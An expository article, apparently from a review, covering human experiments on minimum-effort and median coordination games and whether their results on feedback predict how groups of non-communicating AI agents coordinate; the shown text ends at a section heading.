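# Feedback and convergence in minimum-effort coordination games: do human experiments predict how groups of AI agents coordinate without communicating?

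## The games and the prediction under test

A minimum-effort game, or weakest-link game, is a model of joint work in which each player picks an effort level, pays for it, and earns a reward that depends on the lowest level in the group. Economists have run the game with paid volunteers since 1990 to learn when groups settle on the outcome that is best for everyone and when they get stuck on a worse one. Groups of AI agents face similar problems when they share a task and cannot talk to each other. The human experiments could help predict how these agents behave, especially the experiments on whether people coordinate better when they see more of what the others did. How reliable those predictions are depends on how much groups of people and groups of AI agents have in common.

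The economist Ananish Chaudhuri illustrates the problem with a departing flight. One crew cleans the cabin, another loads the fuel, and a third loads the food. If a single crew lags, the plane leaves late however fast the others work. Hurrying takes effort, and the fuel crew's effort helps only if every other crew hurries too. If they expect the cleaners to be slow, they may as well take their time. Every crew wants the plane to leave on time and would gladly do its part if it could be sure of the others, so none of them is trying to free ride.

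### Payoffs and equilibria

The version of the game that later experimenters took up goes back to van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Every player privately picks a whole number from 1 to 7 and earns

payoff = a + b · (group minimum) − c · (own effort), with b > c > 0.

The constant a only keeps payoffs from going negative. The other two numbers matter more: b is what one more step in the group minimum brings to each player, and c is the price of one more step of the player's own effort. Deck and Nikiforakis (2011), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, used groups of six with a = 0.60, b = 0.25 and c = 0.10, which gives these payoffs in dollars:

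| Own effort | Min. 1 | Min. 2 | Min. 3 | Min. 4 | Min. 5 | Min. 6 | Min. 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.90 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.05 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.20 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 1.35 | – | – |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | – |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.65 |

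The empty cells are impossible outcomes because the group minimum cannot exceed any player's effort. If all six choose 7, each earns $1.65. A player who chooses 1 earns $0.75 whatever the others do. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns $0.15.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Suppose all six players choose 4 and earn $1.20 each. A player who moves up to 5 pays ten cents more for effort without raising the minimum, and earns $1.10. A player who moves down to 3 saves ten cents on effort but loses 25 cents by lowering the minimum, and earns $1.05. At every level, a lone step up loses c and a lone step down loses b − c, so each of the seven common effort levels is an equilibrium. If efforts differ, anyone above the minimum can save money by moving down to it, so no set of unequal definite choices is an equilibrium.

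Across the seven equilibria, each one-unit increase in the common effort raises every player's payoff by b − c, or 15 cents. The efficient equilibrium, the one that pays every player most, therefore has all six players choosing 7. But the secure choice, the one with the highest worst-case payoff, is effort 1.

It is hard to predict from game theory which equilibrium a group will reach. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, points out that the usual tests for ruling out implausible equilibria mostly check whether a player would want to stick to an equilibrium that everyone already expects. All seven equilibria pass. A different principle, payoff dominance, selects 7 because that equilibrium pays every player the most. But choosing 7 on this basis makes sense only for a player who thinks the choice is also obvious to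 all the others, and that they think the same of everyone else.

Economists call this doubt strategic uncertainty, which means not knowing what the other players will choose, even when the rules and payoffs are known. Deck and Nikiforakis told their volunteers the payoffs, the group size and the number of rounds, and also told them that everyone had the same information, so each volunteer was uncertain only about what the other five would choose.

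### How sure a player has to be

The payoffs fix exactly how much confidence a high choice takes. Take a player deciding whether to go one step higher, from k to k + 1. The step costs c for certain. It brings in b only if every other player also chooses at least k + 1, because otherwise the minimum stays where it was. Write p for the probability that they all do. For a player who cares about average earnings in the current round, the step is worth taking when

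p · b > c, or p > c/b.

With the payoffs above, c/b is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. The threshold is the same for someone choosing between efforts 1 and 7 who expects that either all the others will choose 7 or at least one will choose 1. At a 40% chance that all the others choose 7, effort 7 pays $1.65 with probability 40% and $0.15 with probability 60%. Its average payoff is $0.75, exactly what effort 1 pays for certain.

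The 40% threshold is easy to meet with one partner but harder in a larger group, because p is the probability that *all* the others choose the higher level. If they choose independently, and each chooses it with probability q, then p = q^(n−1) in a group of n players. For p to exceed 0.4, q has to exceed about 83% with five others and about 94% with fourteen. The payoffs are the same in each case, and so is the reason to choose 7 if everyone else does, but in a larger group small doubts about each person add up to a larger doubt about the group.

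The payoffs in the 1990 experiment were a little harsher. In the notation used here, van Huyck and colleagues set b at 0.20 and c at 0.10, so the threshold was 0.5. Their large groups had 14 to 16 members, so under independence a player needed roughly 95% confidence in each of the others. Effort in those groups fell toward the lowest level. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, reducing the threshold to zero, nearly everyone chose 7, so misreading of the payoff table is unlikely to explain the decline.

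These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If a player were certain that the other five would all choose alike, perhaps because they had the same training or habits, 40% confidence in the five as a group would be enough. The same would be true with fourteen others. Real groups of people presumably fall between the two cases.

Crawford also notes that this kind of pessimism is self-fulfilling. Most people seem to think the highest effort is a good bet in a small group but a bad one in a large group. If they act on that view, large groups do end up with low minimums.

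### The median game

Some of the trouble comes from letting one person set the result. van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, studied games that remove this feature. In a median game each player's payoff depends on the group's median choice and on the distance between that median and the player's own choice. Kim (1994), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Tacit Communication*, sets out the standard form, for nine players choosing from 1 to 7:

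payoff = 0.60 + 0.10 · (median) − 0.05 · (median − own effort)².

Each player earns more when the median is higher and when their own choice is closer to it. If all nine choose 7, they earn $1.30 each, and if all nine choose 1, they earn $0.70 each. Every common effort level is again an equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone cannot move the median and earns less for being away from it.

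One low choice does much less damage when payoffs depend on the median instead of the minimum. If one of nine players chooses 1 and the other eight choose 7, the median is still 7, so the eight lose nothing and the player who chose 1 loses 50 cents. Up to four of the nine can choose 1 without moving the median. In the six-player minimum-effort game, a single 1 cuts the other five players' payoffs from $1.65 to $0.15 each. Choosing 7 also requires much less confidence in the other players under the median rule. If a player thinks each of eight others independently has a 50% chance of choosing 7, the chance that all eight do, as a minimum of 7 requires, is 1 in 256. The chance that at least four do, which is enough to make the median 7 if the player also chooses 7, is about 64%.

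The median game is not safe, though. A player who chooses 7 when the median is 1 loses $1.10, which is much worse than any payoff in the minimum-effort table. The secure choice is 3, which never pays less than $0.50, so a cautious player moves toward the middle of the scale rather than the bottom. Kim explains the middling first choices of human volunteers this way, and their first median tended to persist. A group that has trouble with the minimum-effort game but manages the median game may be reacting sensibly to two different risks, and experiments on AI agents also need to take into account which game the agents are playing.

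### What a language-model agent is, and two ways it can learn

A language model on its own takes in a text prompt, returns an answer and keeps no memory between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, an ordinary computer program that writes the prompts, reads the answers, calls any outside tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. In a repeated game, the harness puts the rules and the results to date into the prompt, the model answers with a number, and the harness enters that number as the agent's choice. The harness then adds the round's feedback to the record and calls the model again.

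An agent of this kind can change its behavior from round to round through in-context learning, in which the model adapts to the history in its prompt while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, changes the weights. A program scores the model's behavior and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. These adjustments remain after the prompt is cleared, whereas anything the agent learned in context is lost.

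An agent that reads "you earned $0.15" in its prompt has received information about a reward but has not been trained by it. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) treats even long lists of past attempts and their scores, pasted into the prompt of a model with frozen weights, as a form of in-context learning. In-context learning is not always weaker than reinforcement learning. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran one model through 109 programming, database and simulated-laboratory tasks. Letting it reread its earlier attempts raised its success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning raised that to 51.6%. Those tasks had a fixed structure that the agent could discover and reuse, whereas the behavior of other players is less stable because they are adapting at the same time.

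### The prediction

The expectation that human findings will carry over can be set out as an argument:

1. Richer feedback helps human groups converge on good outcomes.
2. Groups of AI agents that cannot communicate face the same problem.
3. They use feedback in a similar way.
4. So richer feedback will help them too.

There is a plausible mechanism behind it. Players in a minimum-effort game may get only aggregate feedback, a single signal about the whole group such as its minimum, or full feedback, which shows them every member's choice. Suppose five players choose 7 and one chooses 1. From the minimum alone, none of the five can tell this round apart from one in which all the others chose 1. With full feedback, they can see that only one player has to change. Full feedback also gives a player some reason to choose 7 at a loss for a round or two, because the others can see the example.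 But full feedback can also do harm. A player who sees five low choices, when the minimum alone could have meant just one, has good reason to lower p, and a group can converge, meaning only that its choices settle, with everyone at 1.

The evidence bears on each premise separately. If any premise fails, the argument does not support its conclusion. The conclusion might still be true, because AI agents could benefit from richer feedback in a different way than humans do.

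Laboratory experiments on the claim about people have had mixed results. Deck and Nikiforakis count four earlier tests of showing players one another's choices after each round. This reduced coordination failure in two of them, while in the other two the groups did as badly as groups without the information.

Whether AI agents face the same problem depends partly on the payoffs, which experimenters can copy. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, put 41 language models into a ten-player game based on the one from 1990. Each player earned twice the lowest effort minus their own, so c/b was 0.5. If the players choose independently, each needs about 93% confidence in each of the nine others to justify high effort. Matching the payoffs does not ensure that agents are as uncertain about each other as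 people are. Ten agents that run on one model may have much better grounds than ten strangers for expecting the same choice from each other, but they may not use them. Many tasks that AI agents share also have a different structure, in which the agents' contributions have to add up and identical choices do not help.

Testing the claim about how agents use feedback requires people and models to play the same game, with a record of how each group responds to the feedback. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) made that comparison in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, using Group Binary Search, a game in which players privately choose numbers that must add up to a hidden target. The study directly tests whether human and model groups use feedback alike, but its players need to reach the correct total and do not have to match the lowest choice.

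## What convergence means in minimum-effort and median games

The prediction is that richer feedback helps groups converge on good outcomes, and "converge" can mean three things here. A group's minimum or median may stay the same from round to round, its members may all come to choose the same number, or they may all come to choose the efficient number, which is 7 on the usual scale. A measure of whether choices have settled does not distinguish a group stuck at 1 from a group that has reached 7. Many human groups have settled, and even agreed, on a number that left everyone worse off than they could have been.

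### The minimum-effort experiments of 1990

van Huyck and colleagues recruited students at Texas A&M University in sets of 14 to 16, and in most sessions they announced only the group minimum after each round. Each set began by playing as one large group for ten rounds. Some sets then played five rounds in which effort cost nothing, followed by five more at the original cost, and some of those went on to play in pairs. Crawford reports where the choices ended up:

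| Version | Players per group | Rounds | Choices by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly effort | 14–16 | 10 | 72% at 1 |
| Free effort | 14–16 | 5 | 96% at 7 |
| Costly effort again | 14–16 | 5 | 84% at 1 |
| Pairs, new partner each round | 2 | 5–10 | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner throughout | 2 | 5–10 | 90% at 7 |

*Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) later returned to the data and reported that 31% of players in the large groups chose 7 in the first round, while only 2% chose 1. By the tenth round, 1 was the most common choice in every group. Each group's minimum was therefore at its lowest possible value, and it could rise only if everyone choosing 1 moved up in the same round. But 28% of players were still choosing higher numbers, so the group minimum had settled before the players' choices matched.

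When effort was free, 84% of the students chose 7 immediately, and nearly all the rest followed. Once effort cost money again, their choices fell to the lowest level in half the time it had taken before, even though they had just seen almost everyone choose 7.

Pairs with fixed partners and pairs with changing partners used the same payoff table. When partners changed every round, 37% chose 7 in the first round, and choices then varied without settling. With a fixed partner, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds. A player who keeps choosing 7 for a round or two with a fixed partner earns less in those rounds, but the partner can learn from this and respond, and both then earn more for the rest of the game. When partners change, most of that later benefit goes to strangers.

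### Why large groups start low

Arithmetic explains part of the gap between pairs and large groups. Suppose each player independently chooses 7 with probability 0.9. The probability that everyone chooses 7 is 0.81 (0.9²) in a pair, 0.53 in a group of six and 0.21 in a group of fifteen.

The students in the 1990 experiment were far from 0.9. If each of fifteen players had a 31% chance of opening with 7, the chance that all of them would do so would be about one in 40 million.

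Group size also mattered over a smaller range in later experiments. Di Girolamo (2015) compared groups of three and six over ten rounds and found that the smaller groups coordinated more successfully.

This arithmetic explains why the first minimum is low, but not why it then falls. If 2% of players chose 1 in the first round, there was about one such player for every three groups, so most groups must have started with a minimum above 1. They could have stayed there, since every common effort level is an equilibrium. To explain why their minimums fell, a theory has to describe how players react to what they see.

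### The median experiments of 1991

The median games, which van Huyck and colleagues ran mostly with fixed groups of nine, produced a very different pattern. Six groups played the standard version, with the payoffs given earlier. Only 15% of players opened with 7. Each group's choices then converged on its first median, usually within five or ten rounds. All six groups reached stable agreement, but at an inefficient level. A group that settles on 4 earns $1.00 per player per round, when it could earn $1.30.

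Two other versions changed the payoffs to find out what players were responding to. One paid nothing to anyone who missed the median, even slightly. A middling choice no longer limited the risk, and 52% opened with 7. The other kept the penalty for distance from the median but removed the reward for a higher one. No level was then better than any other, and 41% opened with 4, the middle of the scale. Players were evidently paying some care to the incentives when they made their first choices. But *An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) points out that in each of the twelve sessions, the median stayed at its first-round level throughout.

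In *When and Why?*, a survey of these experiments, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) warn against attributing the whole contrast between the minimum-effort and median games to the difference between a minimum and a median. The penalties for mistakes also differ. In the minimum-effort game the penalty for choosing too high rises linearly, while in the standard median game the penalty rises with the square of the distance from the median and can take a player's earnings well below zero. This steep penalty may itself have kept players close to the last median, so the experiments of 1990 and 1991 cannot show how much of the persistence came from the median rule alone.

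### Crawford's model of the drift

Crawford explains both patterns with a single account. It describes each player by one number, the effort that looks best to that player given the group result they expect. In the experiments, players round this number to the nearest permitted choice.

The players begin with different private guesses about what the others will do. Player i's first effort is

x(i, 0) = α(0) + ζ(i, 0),

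where α(0) is the average starting point and ζ(i, 0) is the player's personal deviation from it. The deviations average zero across players, and their spread measures strategic uncertainty.

After each round the players see the group result y, which is the minimum in one game and the median in the other, and they move toward it:

x(i, t) = α(t) + β(t) · y(t − 1) + (1 − β(t)) · x(i, t − 1) + ζ(i, t).

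The weight β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1 a player moves all the way to the last group result, and at lower values the player gives some weight to their own earlier view. If β is one half, someone who chose 6 in a group with a minimum of 4 moves to 5, plus or minus a new personal deviation. The term α(t) is a shift shared by all players that fades to zero.

Over the rounds, the players get better at predicting one another, and the deviations shrink. Crawford estimates from the experimental data that they start large and decline steadily to zero. Once they reach zero, everyone's choice matches the group result, and the group stays at whatever level it has reached.

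Where a group settles depends on the effects of deviations along the way. If deviations stopped after the first round, a minimum-effort group would settle on its first minimum, because the lowest player would have no reason to move and the others would come down. While deviations continue, they do not cancel out. A choice one step too high only loses that player some money, but a choice one step too low lowers the minimum, and everyone adjusts toward the new minimum in the next round.

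This downward drift is easy to calculate in the simplest case, where β = 1 and there is no common shift. Each player then chooses the last minimum plus a personal deviation, so the new minimum equals the old one plus the lowest deviation in the group. If the deviations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one effort step, the lowest is on average 0.56 steps below zero in a pair, 1.27 in a group of six and 1.74 in a group of fifteen. If the spread then halves every round, the drops in the group of fifteen total about three and a half steps, which would take a group from 4 or 5 to the bottom of the scale.

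In a median game, the same deviations do not change the median on average, because the middle deviation of nine is as likely to be positive as negative. The spread around the median still narrows. The model therefore produces a strong drift in the minimum-effort game, where the first round has no lasting influence, and no drift in the median game, where the first round has a strong influence.

The model also explains why choices kept shifting in the randomly matched pairs. Under the 1990 payoffs, choosing one more step of effort raised a player's expected payoff if the partner was more likely than not to choose at least that much. With a partner drawn at random from the room, this was true exactly when more than half of the room chose at least that much. The best choice therefore followed the median of the whole room, although each pair's payoffs depended on its own minimum. Players saw only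 their own pair's minimum, which was a noisy indicator of what the room was choosing, so their expectations converged slowly.

Direct evidence on how players adjust their effort is consistent with them moving toward the previous round's result. In *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023) followed 78 fixed groups of four playing a minimum-effort game in Copenhagen. Depending on the version of the game, players who had chosen above the minimum cut their effort in the next round in 51% to 71% of cases, while players at the minimum raised theirs in only 8% to 24%.

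Players in Crawford's model ignore their own influence on the group. That is reasonable in a group of fifteen but not in a fixed pair, so Crawford leaves out the fixed pairs. Even in groups, though, some real players seem to try to lead. In *Leading to Efficient Coordination*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022) asked players in every round what minimum they expected from the others, and found that many systematically chose a higher number than that. The model also assumes that players' personal deviations are independent of one another. If all fifteen players deviated by the same amount in the same direction, the minimum would have no more tendency to sink than the median.

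### The cost of effort

Goeree and Holt showed that lowering the cost of effort changes the outcome. Standard theory gives no reason to expect this, because the equilibria stay the same. In their game, each player in a pair chose an effort from 110 to 170 and earned the lower of the two efforts minus c times their own. They ran six sessions of ten students, with new partners in each of ten rounds, and set c to 1/4 in three sessions and 3/4 in the other three.

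Average first-round choices were similar in both conditions, near the middle of the range. By the last three rounds, average effort was 159 in the low-cost condition and 126 in the high-cost condition, and every low-cost session finished with higher effort than every high-cost session. In sessions with groups of three, effort also started at similar levels, then rose when c was 1/10 and fell when c was 1/2.

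Goeree and Holt predict whether a group's effort will be high or low using its potential, which is the shared benefit from the group minimum minus the effort costs of all the players. When one player changes effort, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. If all n players move up one step together, the potential changes by b − nc, where b and c are the value and cost of a step, as before. Goeree and Holt therefore predict high effort when nc is less than b and low effort when nc is greater than b.

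The effect of group size therefore depends on the cost of effort, and three players need not do worse than two if that cost is low enough. The rule also fits most of the 1990 results. In the large groups, nc was seven or eight times b, and effort collapsed. When effort was free, nc was zero, and effort rose to the highest level. In pairs, nc exactly equalled b, so the rule favored no level, and the randomly matched pairs showed no trend.

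Because players do not behave so neatly, Goeree and Holt add errors to the model, with errors less likely the more money they lose. They estimated the size of the errors from the sessions in pairs, then predicted that groups of three would choose an average effort of 154 when effort cost little and 129 when it cost more. The high-cost session ended close to its prediction. In the low-cost session, everyone chose the highest possible effort in every round after round 7. Such complete agreement fits Crawford's account, in which errors die out, better than one in which errors persist. The sessions in pairs look more like the account with persistent errors, since choices still varied in the final rounds. Constantly changing partners may have kept those players uncertain.

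Goeree and Holt also tried a median game with groups of three, in which players received the median effort minus the cost of their own effort. Average effort in the last three rounds was 157 at a cost of 0.1 and 113 at a cost of 0.6, so a median rule does not by itself tie a group to its starting point. Unlike the 1991 game, however, this one adds a temptation to free ride, because one player can cut effort without moving the median. At a cost of 0.4, the averages in two sessions stayed roughly flat and ended at 136 and 138, near the middle of the scale, but about two thirds of the individual choices in the final rounds were within 10 points of one end or the other. Most players had split between very high and very low efforts, which the average alone would not show.

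### More rounds

A longer game ought to help, because a player who gives up earnings for a few rounds to lead the others to higher effort has more time to recover them. In *Time horizon and equilibrium selection in tacit coordination games*, Berninghaus and Ehrhart (1998) studied fixed groups of eight. One group in six reached the efficient equilibrium in games of 10 rounds, three in six in games of 30, and five in six in games of 90. They kept the total money at stake the same, so each round of the longest game was worth only a ninth as much as a round of the shortest. The longer games might therefore have succeeded because trying a higher effort risked less money per round, rather than because players had more time to recover their losses.

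Gärtner and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by independently varying the number of rounds (10 or 50) and the stakes per round (a fivefold difference). They found no effect of either. Three of 38 groups reached the efficient equilibrium in the short games, and 4 of 40 did in the long ones. With 78 groups, the study had a better than 94% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

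Opening choices were similar in the two studies, and the difference arose after the first round. In the original experiment, players at the minimum raised their effort in 48% to 68% of cases, several times as often as in Copenhagen. The payoffs are unlikely to explain this. Effort cost more in Copenhagen relative to what it could bring in, but the smaller groups more than made up for that. By the earlier reasoning about confidence, a player needed to be about 87% sure of each of three others in Copenhagen, and about 91% sure of each of seven others in the original. A likelier explanation is that Berninghaus and Ehrhart imposed a time limit and repeated a player's last choice if the player did nothing, which may have kept high choices in place long enough for others to follow. Chance is also a real possibility, since the original result rests on six groups per condition.

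In the long Copenhagen games, groups settled without improving. The switching rate, the share of players who change their choice from one round to the next, was 54% over the first ten rounds with low stakes and 29% over all fifty. Average effort over the fifty rounds was only 2.75, little more than half a step above the average minimum. But effort jumped when Gärtner and colleagues announced a new series of rounds, even in groups whose membership had not changed, and then sank again within a few rounds. A low result that looks permanent may persist partly because players have no occasion when they all expect each other to try again.

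### Who the players are

Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, found that groups of six in Copenhagen often reached the efficient equilibrium of the standard game. Groups in other countries had done much worse in experiments with the same design, and within Copenhagen, minimum effort was higher in groups with a larger share of Danes. With six players and the usual payoffs, nc is three times b, so Goeree and Holt's rule predicts low effort. Players who have good reason to trust one another can evidently coordinate on high effort despite unfavorable payoffs.

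Nationality may explain little of this. Gärtner and colleagues also worked in Copenhagen, with smaller groups but a higher cost of effort, and groups with more Danes did no better. The only group characteristic that clearly predicted a higher final minimum was the members' average score on a short test of whether people check an intuitive but wrong answer. Age also seems to matter little. *Coordination Games Played by Children and Teenagers* (Glätzle-Rützler, Sutter and Zoller, 2024) found no robust overall effect of age among 718 players aged 9 to 18.

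### How common failure is

A basic conclusion of Colin Camerer's well-known textbook, based on the early experiments, is that coordination failure is common. Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the studies that followed and concluded instead that failure is likely to be "the exception rather than the rule", in the laboratory and outside it. They list more than a dozen changes that raise effort, including lower effort costs, smaller groups, fixed partners and a chance to talk before playing.

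Some changes to these games have helped groups coordinate on better outcomes. In 1993 Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil auctioned nine places in the standard median game among eighteen people before each round. All eight groups bid the price so high that only the efficient equilibrium could repay it, and then reached that equilibrium within three to five rounds. The players never spoke, but each could infer from the price what the others must be expecting. Roberto Weber started with a very small group and added members slowly, making sure that newcomers knew the group's record, and effort stayed high as the group grew. More recently, Riedl and co-authors let players choose whom to interact with. High performers shut out low performers in the early rounds, the low performers raised their effort, and even large groups reached full efficiency.

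These experiments show that groups can avoid coordination failure, but not that failure is rare. The same survey reports that several research teams ran the original game as a baseline, with groups of 6 to 14, and reproduced the fall to the lowest effort level. It also lists a longer horizon as a remedy, but that finding has since failed to replicate. In the Copenhagen study, 71 of 78 groups missed the efficient equilibrium even though each had only four members. Devetag and Ortmann themselves acknowledge that summarizing experiments can hardly settle how widespread failure is.

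They are optimistic about coordination outside the laboratory because many of the remedies are common in everyday life, where people usually talk, watch one another and learn how others have behaved before. A group whose members cannot communicate loses some of the most reliable remedies. It can still benefit from low effort costs, small size, stable membership and gradual growth, but these are usually up to whoever sets up the group rather than its members.

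## What richer feedback means and when it helped human groups

The first premise, that richer feedback helps human groups converge on good outcomes, covers several different changes. An experimenter can show players more of the group, show it to them sooner, or show it to them more often. In the earlier example of six players, five choose 7 and one chooses 1. What one of the five learns depends on the kind of feedback:

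| Feedback | What a player who chose 7 learns |
|---|---|
| Group minimum | The lowest choice was 1 |
| Full distribution | Five players chose 7 and one chose 1 |
| Individual choices | The same, and which member chose 1 |
| Neighbours' choices | What two particular members chose, and nothing about the other three |
| Real-time view | What others are choosing while everyone can still change |
| More frequent rounds | The same signal as before, but more often |

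The full distribution and individual choices are both forms of full feedback, but they differ over several rounds because the distribution does not show who made each choice. If it contains a single 1 three rounds in a row, players cannot tell whether the same member chose 1 each time or three members each chose it once.

A real-time view and more frequent rounds also give players new ways to act, not just more information. A player who sees the others' choices before they are final can respond before anyone is paid, so players can use a high number to send a message. More rounds give players more chances to try again. If groups do better under either change, the extra information may not be the reason.

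### What players cannot tell from the minimum

Many different rounds produce the same minimum. Take a group of four whose members choose either high effort or zero, and a player who chose high effort and then learns that the minimum was 0. At least one of the other three must have chosen 0. If the player believes that each of them independently chose high effort with probability q, the probability that exactly one lagged behind is

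3q²(1 − q) / (1 − q³).

The top line is the chance of exactly one laggard among three players, and the bottom line is the chance of at least one. An optimist with q = 0.7 and a pessimist with q = 0.3 draw very different conclusions from the same minimum:

| Belief about each other player | One laggard | Two laggards | Three laggards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% likely to choose high | 67% | 29% | 4% |
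| 30% likely to choose high | 19% | 45% | 35% |

The optimist, who thinks that probably only one person has to change, has much more reason than the pessimist to choose high effort again. Full feedback would replace both guesses with the true number. A pessimist who learned that only one member was choosing low effort might keep choosing high effort, while an optimist who learned that three were might give up. Full feedback should therefore help groups in which several members are already trying, but it may speed up the decline of groups in which hardly anyone is.

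A laggard learns even less from the minimum. If a player chooses 0, the minimum is 0 and the player's own payoff is the same whatever the others choose. A lone laggard is the only person who could raise the group's result, but cannot tell that the other three chose higher effort levels.

A low minimum is even harder to interpret in larger groups. With fourteen others, each 70% likely to choose high effort, the chance that a minimum of 0 comes from a single low-effort player is only 4%, and the average number of low-effort players is about four. Players would learn much more from full feedback in such a group, but most of it would be discouraging. If each of four low-effort players had an even chance of raising their effort in the next round, all four would do so only one time in sixteen.

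### Recovering from low effort

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations*, an experiment published in 2006, tested whether full feedback helps groups recover once coordination has failed. They recruited students in Barcelona and Cleveland and put them in fixed groups of four "employees" for 30 rounds. In each round an employee spent 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours on a task and earned

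payoff = 200 − 5 · (own hours) + B · (group minimum).

The bonus rate B was either 6 or 10. Working ten more hours reduced an employee's payoff by 50 points. If the other three employees also worked ten more hours, the employee's bonus rose by 60 points when B was 6 and by 100 when B was 10. To expect a gain from working more, an employee therefore had to be about 94% sure that each of the others would do the same when B was 6, and about 79% sure when B was 10.

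The bonus could change after every ten rounds. Some groups played in the order 6/10/10, so that they would first fall to low effort and then have a stronger incentive to raise it. Others played in the order 10/10/6, which tested whether successful groups would keep their effort high after the bonus fell. Within each order, some groups saw only the minimum after each round and others saw all four choices. There were 39 groups, nine with full feedback in the 6/10/10 order and ten in each of the other three conditions.

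In the first ten rounds of the 6/10/10 order, the two kinds of feedback led to almost identical results. When the bonus rose in round 11, many players in both conditions raised their effort, and the average minimum rose by similar amounts. In the groups that saw only the minimum, the average minimum leveled off in round 12 and individual effort began to fall, while both kept rising in the groups with full feedback.

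Brandts and Cooper traced the difference to the players who had chosen more than the group minimum in the previous round, whom they call leaders. Leaders tended to cut their effort sharply in both conditions, but the average cut was 75% larger when they saw only the minimum.

The payoffs show why persistence mattered. A player who chose 40 while someone else chose 0 earned nothing that round, when choosing 0 would have earned 200. If the whole group chose 40, each player earned 400. Compared with choosing 0, a round of waiting therefore lost a player 200 and a round of success gained 200. A leader with nine rounds left could wait for up to four of them and still come out ahead, provided that the others then caught up. Waiting was a reasonable gamble if one player was lagging, but a poor one if three were.

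Laggards (players who had chosen the minimum) raised their effort slightly on average under either kind of feedback. This is surprising because full feedback gives them the most new information. The definition of a laggard may partly explain the result, since it includes all four players when they choose the same number, even if their group has already reached 40 and cannot go higher. Full feedback produced more such groups, which could hide a stronger response from laggards who could still raise their effort. In an earlier experiment by the same economists, laggards tended to follow large increases by others, a pattern that standard learning models failed to reproduce.

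The advantage of full feedback also grew over time. In the more cautious of two statistical analyses, the extra rise immediately after the bonus increase was only weakly significant, but the further gains in rounds 16 to 25 were clearer. Some of those gains followed the break before round 21, when the experimenters announced that the bonus would stay at 10. Groups with full feedback improved again after the break, while groups that saw only the minimum did not. Players in the Copenhagen study by Gärtner and colleagues also saw only the minimum, and their effort jumped only briefly after restarts. The effect of a restart may last longer when players can see each other's choices.

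### A pay cut and the effect of history

Brandts and Cooper had also expected full feedback to protect successful groups when the bonus fell. In the 10/10/6 order, it helped from early on. Players in both conditions began with similar effort, but effort then declined in groups that saw only the minimum and held largely steady in groups with full feedback.

The two kinds of groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to the cut in round 21. Neither kind collapsed, and many players who saw only the minimum even raised their effort when the new block began, although those attempts soon failed. Because there was no collapse to prevent, the result leaves open whether full feedback would protect a group in which some members do start to cut back.

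Full feedback also made a group's history matter more. Among groups that saw only the minimum, those that started with a bonus of 10 and those that moved up to it from 6 had similar results at that bonus. With full feedback, the groups that moved up from 6 eventually did better than those that had been at 10 all along, so the increase itself seems to have helped. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, which used full feedback throughout, the size of the increase made little difference, so players may have treated it mainly as a cue to raise their effort together. The increase prompted some players to lead under either kind of feedback, but full feedback made their attempts more likely to succeed.

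### A larger test with a weaker result

Feri and colleagues compared the same two kinds of feedback in 62 groups of four in Innsbruck. Players chose efforts from 110 to 170 for 30 rounds, and the cost of each unit of effort switched between 0.1 and 0.5 every ten rounds. Half the groups started with the low cost and half with the high cost. After each round, players saw either the minimum or the anonymous distribution of all four choices.

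Among groups that started with low effort costs, the average minimum rose by 12 points between the first five rounds and the next five with full feedback, but by only 3.7 points when groups saw only the minimum. Among groups that started with high effort costs, it rose moderately with full feedback and stayed flat without it. When effort costs then fell, the groups that saw only the minimum caught up, with their average minimum rising from 133 to 151, compared with 140 to 151 in the groups with full feedback. Similar numbers of groups in the two conditions eventually reached the highest effort level, but those with full feedback reached it sooner.

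This differs from the 2006 result, in which groups that saw only the minimum could not make full use of better incentives. The Innsbruck groups had an easier task. At a cost of 0.1, a player needed to be only about 46% sure that each of the other three would choose higher effort, compared with 79% under the higher bonus in the earlier experiment. They also started from the middle of the scale rather than the bottom. But the low cost cannot be the whole explanation, because full feedback did help the groups that had a low cost from the start. Perhaps the fall in cost gave players enough reason to expect higher effort from one another without needing to see it.

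The expectations the Innsbruck players stated in each round offer some evidence on why full feedback helps. Among players who had seen the same minimum and made the same choice in the previous round, those with full feedback tended to expect a higher minimum from the others than those without it. In groups that started with low effort costs, players with full feedback who had exceeded the minimum in one round were also more persistent in choosing above their own expectations in the next. This fits the smaller retreats of leaders in the 2006 experiment. In groups that started with high effort costs, full feedback did not increase this persistence, and it also made less difference to the results.

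### Experiments in which full feedback did not help

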